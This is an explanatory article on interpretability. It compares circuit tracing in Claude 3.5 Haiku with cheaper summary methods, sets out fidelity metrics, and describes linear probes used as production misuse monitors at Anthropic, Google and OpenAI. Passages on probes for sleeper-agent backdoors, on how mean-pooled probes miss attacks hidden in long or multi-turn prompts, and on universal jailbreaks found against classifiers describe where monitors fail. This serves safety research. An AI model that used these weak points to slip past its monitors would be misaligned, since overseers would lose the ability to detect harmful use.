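# Scalable interpretability methods that summarise a model's internals instead of tracing its circuits

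## What circuit tracing shows and what it costs

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers choose the training data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to pick a word. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those rules from the numbers inside the network. Circuit tracing, one of its most detailed methods, reconstructs the internal steps that led from one prompt to one word. Less demanding methods skip the steps and describe only what the network represents at a given moment. The easiest way to see what they leave out is to compare them with a traced circuit.

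A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main kinds of component. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, while a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within one position using many simple units called neurons. Each component takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it. The resulting running sum of all earlier components' outputs at a position is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a model with 60 layers reading 100 tokens has 6,000 of them.

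Reading an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable concept, such as the state of Texas. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together compute part of an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features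 for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Researchers traced the first language-model circuits by hand, in far smaller networks. A well-known example is the induction head, an attention component found in models with two layers and no MLPs. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Aunt" and copies it. Researchers had to start with a specific hypothesis and design tests for it. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, presented a general procedure that needs no hypothesis in advance. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, on one prompt.

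### Building an attribution graph

Circuit tracing starts by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder, the better-known tool for finding features, reconstructs the activation it is given, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) explains why this matters for circuits. A sparse-autoencoder feature tends to be a dense mixture of many neurons, so following its effect through an MLP to a later feature may mean accounting for an infeasible number of neurons, which a transcoder bypasses.

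Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ. The transcoder first computes how active each of its features is,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

where E(ℓ) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then estimates the MLP's output at that layer from the features of that layer and all earlier ones,

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

with a separate learned matrix D for each pair of layers. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active and the words that it makes more likely.

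Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a model whose behaviour diverges from the original's. So for each prompt, the researchers build a local version that matches the original exactly. They fix the attention patterns (which earlier positions each attention component drew on) and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model, and add error terms that correct the transcoder's errors. Because this guarantees that the outputs match, the match is not evidence that the two models compute them in the same way.

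With those parts frozen, features act on one another linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the frozen paths from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention. The edges coming into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the likely output words and for the error terms.

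Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix N, they add up paths of every length:

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The matrix B gives the total influence, direct and indirect, of every node on every other. Pruning first keeps the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

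Several features in a graph often play the same role for the prompt, so a researcher merges them by hand into a supernode. In one graph of a model completing an acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, when all that matters is that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms but found none that covered all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) have since automated this grouping, the latter for about 5 to 60 cents a graph.

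Circuit tracing produces a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it on the original model, the researchers suppress or amplify a supernode there and check whether the other supernodes and the output change as the graph predicts. They settle the labels and groupings before measuring anything, which guards against fitting the explanation to the result. The test is still coarse, because it usually changes several features at once, and the researchers typically try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

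### "Rabbit" before the second line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing something sensible and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Although it emits one token at a time, the model could also choose the last word first and write towards it.

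They computed the graph backwards from "rabbit", and important parts of it were at the line break, before the second line began. Features on the "it" of "grab it" activated features for rhyming with that sound. These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn activated features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit". In a second graph, computed for the word "like" in the middle of the line, the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". So the candidate ending apparently influenced the words leading up to it.

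The interventions agree with this reading. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote a line that ended, as Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), in "a powerful habit". With a feature for "green" injected, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", at the cost of the rhyme. Position mattered a good deal: when the researchers steered at one token at a time and watched the final word, only the line break had any effect. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. (One of the lines they print as a success ends in "a timid hare".)

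It is less clear how general this is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the transcoder lacked features for the missing words or the model does not always plan. Other models often behave differently. Hanna and Ameisen (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) traced circuits in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found features that track the rhyme, but little evidence that a chosen ending shapes the words before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) could change the rhyme by steering at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, though, the finding about the couplet is about as well supported as any from circuit tracing, and researchers have since re-examined the couplet with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns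 an activation into English.

### The price of a graph, and what it misses

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that circuit tracing takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues are slightly more optimistic. They write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with validation taking additional time. Those times are for graphs that worked, and they roughly estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a failed graph took as long to read as a successful one, each satisfying explanation would take four to eight hours before validation.

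Circuit tracing also requires training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. The training is done once per model, but the reading has to be repeated for every prompt.

Circuit tracing gives only an approximate account of a model. Without its error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model produced the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a graph, this error appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When the researchers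 tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal any further back.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the graphs predict what happens in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph matched the effect of removing the first feature from the original model fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about nearby steps than about the long chains that are much of the reason for drawing one.

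Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also omits why the model attended to particular tokens, and records only what information moved between them. For a text containing "Aunt Sally", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku runs straight from "Sally" to "Sally". It leaves out the matching of one "Aunt" with the other, which is the central function of an induction head and which older hand-traced work had explained. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this might count as a regression. In their other example, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly picks option B. The graph attributes this to features for tokens that follow "(b)" and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention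 patterns.

Even a perfect attribution graph would explain only one output on one prompt. *The circuits research landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others from five organisations, calls these graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general. Graphs have become easy to generate. Anthropic released open-source tools for making them in May 2025, and by the time of the review users had made over 7,000 on the public site Neuronpedia. Reading them is harder, and a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering produces 2,000 outputs, each with its own graph.

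### Describing an activation without its history

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath distinguish between taking apart a model's representations and taking apart the computations built on them. Attribution graphs take apart the computations. A summary method works on the representations, describing what an activation contains without tracing how the model computed it. The description can be a score, a ranked list of words, a set of labelled features or a paragraph of English. At the line break in the carrot couplet, a good summary would include "rabbit" and perhaps "habit", but it would not show that those words were there because of the sound of "grab it", or that "rabbit" then led the model to write "like a".

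It would not establish that the model uses the word, either. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested separately whether a model's activations hold information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses it, for rhyming couplets in three families of open models. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyme word from an activation. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in roughly 63% of samples at the most effective layer, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never switched, because those models kept drawing on the rhyme word at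 the end of the first line. The information about the rhyme at their line breaks had next to no effect on what they wrote.

A summary method doesn't show the steps of a computation, but it can be applied more widely. Ma and Rui covered more than ten models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, without training any transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen, who describe their study as the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date, traced circuits in five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The difference in coverage is even larger within a single model. Once someone has built a summary tool for a layer, it can describe the activation at any token of any prompt, and nobody has to prune a graph or group features by hand. For the model that reasons for 2,000 tokens, getting 2,000 descriptions only requires running the tool on each token.

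## How fidelity and coverage are measured

Descriptions of a model's internals are useful only if they are accurate. Researchers mean several different things by calling a description faithful, and a description can be faithful in any one of these senses but not the others. Suppose a tool reads the activation at the line break of the carrot couplet and returns "playful verse about a carrot, next line ends in 'rabbit'". One could check whether this text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, or whether it is true of the poem so far. One could also check whether the "rabbit" in the activation caused the model to end the line that way, or whether a person who has read the description can predict what the model would write after a different first line.

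### Rebuilding the activation

Some summaries contain enough to attempt a reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder adds its features back together. A natural language autoencoder passes its English text to a second model, the reconstructor, which outputs a vector. The usual score for the result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. Write h for an activation, ĥ for its reconstruction and h̄ for the mean activation over the test set. Then

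FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over the test set and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A tool that always returns the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

For example, the four single-entry activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5. Their squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If a tool rebuilds the activations as 3, 4, 6 and 7, its squared errors add up to 2, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

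Suppose each activation also has a second entry, with the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, which could be a rare warning signal. Its mean is 0.25 and its squared distances from the mean add up to 0.75, so the total for both entries rises to 20.75. A tool that rebuilds the first entry perfectly but always returns 0.25 for the second has an FVE of 1 − 0.75/20.75, or about 0.96. This score is higher than before, although the tool has lost the warning signal completely.

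Real models can be far more lopsided than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten open models and found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers, because a few entries take enormous values. If w is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained part splits into

1 − FVE = w (1 − FVE along the direction) + (1 − w) (1 − FVE elsewhere)

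In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the variance lies along one dominant direction. Sparse autoencoders for the model explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

FVE figures from different papers are often not comparable. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses zero instead of the mean as its baseline. With that baseline, the first example above scores 1 − 2/120, or 0.98, and a tool that always guessed 5 would score 0.83. The paper also excludes tokens with massive activations, which make up fewer than one in a thousand but would otherwise dominate the score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) first rescales every activation to length 1, so its FVE reflects errors in an activation's direction but not its size.

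A high FVE also doesn't make a description true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction only tests whether a text identifies an activation. A library's shelf number identifies a book without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The system's developer, Chalnev, took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

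### Running the model on the reconstruction

FVE weights directions by their variance, but a direction's variance can be a poor measure of how much the model's predictions depend on it. According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, hold 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. Keeping only those two dimensions ruins its predictions.

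A more direct test is to put the reconstruction in the activation's place, let the remaining layers run on it, and see how much worse the model predicts text. The measure is the model's loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The plainest score is the rise in loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, use a rescaled version called loss recovered:

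loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the loss of the untouched model, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. With made-up values of 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score is 0.95. Zeroing an activation raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well, so some researchers substitute the mean activation. If that gave a loss of 7.0, the same reconstruction would score 0.9.

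A rise in loss is hard to judge on its own, so researchers sometimes express it as an equivalent reduction in training compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which inserting a 16-million-feature dictionary into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Loss is still an average over ordinary text, so omitting a feature that matters on one prompt in ten thousand will barely change it. Like FVE, the test also needs a vector to put back into the model, so it can't be used to grade a probe's score or a written answer to a question.

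### Checking statements against the text

When a summary is in English, researchers can check its claims one by one. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a language model to split each explanation into atomic claims, which each make a single assertion. The same language model compares every claim with the text the original model had processed up to the point being explained, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. It must quote the relevant passage when it labels a claim supported or contradicted. Assertion risk is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported. In one of their examples, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation is right that the text is about somebody's real name, but wrongly gives that name as "Kristopher Ellis".

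A tool could bring its assertion risk down to zero by producing nothing but "a passage of English". Something like this happened when Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims throughout training: with enough of it, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues therefore also measure how much a reader can learn from an explanation. A second judge sees only the explanation and answers a question about the text. It then answers the same question from the explanation of a near-identical text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". The score is

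log [ p(correct answer | right explanation) / p(correct answer | wrong explanation) ]

An explanation that mentions only a loan of a book scores 0. If the correct explanation raises the judge's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, it scores ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69.

These checks use the text as a stand-in for the activation, but the two don't always match. At the couplet's line break, nothing written so far supports the claim "the next line ends in 'rabbit'", yet it may be the most accurate claim in the description. A claim can also be true of the text without being in the activation, if the tool guessed it or inferred it through text inversion, which means recovering the surrounding text and reasoning from that. Claims about what the model believes or intends have no source text to check against.

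Researchers have tried using the reconstruction to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues delete one claim at a time and measure how much worse the rebuilt activation gets, but they found the signal too noisy to settle individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also uses the drop in reconstruction quality to measure how well the activation supports a claim.

### Testing a cause

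To find out whether the model uses what a summary names, researchers change the activation and watch the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. They can set a feature to zero, replace an activation with one from another prompt, or steer, which means adding a vector:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the direction of the change and α is its strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtain Δ with a natural language autoencoder. They edit the explanation, for instance from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuild an activation from each version, and subtract one from the other. The measure is how often the behaviour changes in the predicted way. It needs a control, such as a random vector, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes.

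RAVEL, a test in Karvonen and colleagues' suite, also measures whether editing a model's features changes facts it should leave alone. For example, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how well the model retains the others.

Even when removing a feature or steering along a direction has a clear effect, the result can be misleading. Delisle and Tan found that many of the features that did the most damage when removed were artefacts of the dictionary. Several features together rebuilt the dominant direction, and their leftover parts cancelled out. Removing one feature upset the cancellation, which accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they checked. Šekrst and Geld point out that steering can change behaviour as expected even if the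 direction is mislabelled. A direction labelled "the model believes this is a test" might really encode that the prompt looks artificial, and steering along it would have the same effect. An intervention is therefore good evidence that a direction matters to the output, but weaker evidence that its label is right.

### Predicting what the model would do

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a behaviour, but they can test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. If a model ended the second line of a poem with "rabbit" because it rhymes with "grab it" at the end of the first, then changing the end of the first line should change the last word of the second. Researchers can check this by running the model on the changed prompt.

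*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines counterfactual simulatability using a test in which an observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation. The observer then either predicts the model's output on a changed input or declares that the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. Precision is the fraction of predictions that are right. If the observer makes predictions for eight of ten changed inputs and gets six right, precision is 0.75. Generality is how varied the inputs are for which the observer can make a prediction. An explanation that only covers trivial rewordings of the original prompt can have perfect precision but almost no generality. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) computes generality as one minus the average pairwise similarity of those inputs. It also adapts precision to open-ended writing by having the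 observer predict a set of possible outputs instead of one.

A capable observer can often predict a model's behaviour from the conversation alone, so a fair test compares the interpretability tool with a transcript-only baseline, an investigator who can't see the model's internals. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a test called CHIVE.

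Tests of whether an explanation describes the text are easily mistaken for tests of whether it explains the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show a model about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square, and check whether explanations reveal if the square marks the right answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing test behaviour with a similar set-up, in which the square marks the right option 30 times and then a wrong one. When the model gets the last question wrong, they check whether explanations reveal if the square misled the model. They determine whether it did by removing the last square and seeing if the model's choice changes.

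### Four axes of coverage

Coverage is the range of tokens, layers, prompts and concepts that a method can be applied to. An attribution graph covers every layer for a single output, whereas most summary methods can be applied to any token of any prompt, but only at a single layer.

A method that can read any token may still be run on only some of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens of the response when checking a transcript for signs that a model suspected a test. If a response has 2,000 tokens and the suspicion can be read at only ten of them, a random sample of 50 has about a 22% chance of including at least one. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. This takes fewer readings, but it dilutes anything that is present at only one position.

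Reading only some of a model's layers misses less than the number of skipped layers suggests, because much of what one layer adds to the residual stream is still there several layers later. But some of that information becomes harder to read in later layers. When Bazzani and Mossing injected a concept at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, their tool named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the layer the tool was trained on.

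The range of prompts a tool covers depends largely on the text used to build it. Sharkey and colleagues cite dictionaries trained on general web-style text that mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had one. The missing feature is also a gap in the concepts covered, which are the hardest part of coverage to measure because nobody has a full list of what a model represents. Board games are an exception because researchers can list the properties of the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well individual features detect each of these properties in a model trained on chess transcripts. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes on the same model and 0.11 for dictionaries for an untrained model.

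The fidelity and coverage a method achieves in practice depend on the compute needed to build it once and to run it on each token. A linear probe needs one multiplication for each entry of the activation. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation using a model as large as the one under study, so describing a 2,000-token response at a single layer requires generating about a million tokens.

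### Why a gain on one measure may not carry over

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from "some decoder can find this information in the activation" to "this account predicts behaviour that it was not fitted to". Evidence for one level is not evidence for the next. For example, in Ma and Rui's work on couplets, Qwen3-32B's activation at the line break contained information about the coming rhyme, but the model barely used that information from that position.

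Training on one measure can also worsen another. A description has limited room, and reconstruction training fills it with whatever helps rebuild the activation. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every test improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to name a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written. Training on something other than reconstruction can, in turn, make reconstruction worse. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares dictionaries that raise the model's loss by similar amounts, and those not trained directly on reconstruction are much worse at recovering the direction of the activation.

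Some of the disagreement between measures is noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared how different measures rank the same sparse autoencoders. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for clearly different designs, but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. Chanin trained each variant three times from different random starting points, and on several measures a different variant scored best each time.

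## Linear probes: one question asked of every token

A linear probe converts an activation into a single number that indicates how likely it is that a property chosen in advance is present, such as a user wanting help with a cyberattack or the model being about to deceive someone. A probe's accuracy is easier to measure than the accuracy of a paragraph of English, because researchers can run the probe on examples with known answers and count the mistakes. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every token a deployed model processes, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use them to catch misuse.

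### Training a probe

The most common version, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026), is a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. For the activation h(t) at token t, the probe computes

z(t) = w · h(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

where w has one weight for each entry of the activation and b is a constant. The score z(t), called a logit, can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%.

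To find w and b, researchers collect examples with and without the property, run the model on them and save the activations. They then leave the model unchanged and adjust w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones.

A simpler recipe skips the optimisation and takes the difference of means:

w = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

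Probes can work when trained on very few, generic examples. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then pursue a harmful goal. The probes' training examples were question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes had an AUC above 0.99, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Deception that arises without deliberate training may be harder to detect this way.

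### From token scores to a verdict on a conversation

A probe scores every token, but labels usually apply to a whole conversation, so developers need a rule for pooling the scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that the obvious rule, taking the mean, fails on long inputs. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed short prompts. When they hid attack requests in very long prompts padded with code from software repositories, the mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the requests.

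Suppose, for example, that a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to the attack and score +10, while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the maximum instead would catch the attack, but it would give a long prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of this length would have a 59% chance of being flagged.

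Most practical rules are compromises between the two. One is an exponential moving average, which blends each new score with the running average so far:

m(t) = α z(t) + (1 − α) m(t−1)

The probe's classification depends on the highest value m(t) reaches. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so a token's influence halves with each step. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token. The design Kramár and colleagues prefer computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. Both attention designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not strictly linear.

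| Method | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

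The moving average flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, despite its good results in the last two columns. The ten-token windows largely solved the length problem without any long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

Monitoring a response while the model is still writing it creates a different difficulty. Suppose two conversations share the same harmless opening, and only one of them later turns harmful. If training applies each conversation's label to all its tokens, it pushes the probe towards 50% on the opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with this by weighting the tokens. They average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens to get z̄(t), and multiply the loss at each token by

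weight(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the positions s in the conversation and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, the value they used, a token with a smoothed logit of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation is very costly. Using the weighting and the smoothing together let through fewer attacks than using either alone.

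### The cost of a second opinion

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of serving a model if the judge is about as capable as the model it monitors. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a judge needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

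Despite this saving, a probe can catch attacks nearly as well as a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separately trained classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of its size. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chats, then tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the Haiku one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

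The results for Gemini are a little less favourable than the paper's summary of them. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested, but in their main results that probe has a weighted error of 2.5%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It is still impressive that the probe comes so close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

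Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. The preferred Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 77 false alarms for every attack it caught. Developers therefore tend to use a probe as a first filter and send the suspicious cases to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain ones. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

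### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from live traffic. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

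They ran the system on production traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so at most one query in 2,000 would have been wrongly refused. The second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated, so the probe alone would have been unsuitable for blocking users at that threshold.

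The system used about a fortieth of the compute of a single Haiku-sized classifier run on everything. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, whereas the first generation of these classifiers added 23%. The system was also harder to break. Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

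The same design now covers other risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and passes flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini.

OpenAI introduced a similar safeguard in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), "activation classifiers" monitor the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, though OpenAI doesn't say whether they are linear. When a classifier fires, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. On deliberately difficult test cases, the complete monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The UK AI Security Institute still found universal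 jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expected to find more.

Running a probe in production also takes some engineering, because most interpretability software doesn't work inside the programs that serve models to many users at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that does. An operator can run a probe inline, where it can stop a response before the next token but may slow the response down, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay but may give its warning too late. Small numerical differences between serving set-ups seem to matter little. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found them harmless when the probes read the prompt.

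### What a high score means

Training finds a direction that separates the two sets of examples, but that direction may not represent the property the researchers wanted to detect. If all the attacks in a training set concern computers and all the harmless prompts concern cooking, a probe that detects computing will get a perfect score. Kramár and colleagues guard against this with "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Their preferred probe still flagged 6.7% of these, about ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%, so distinguishing such requests from attacks is hard for a language model too.

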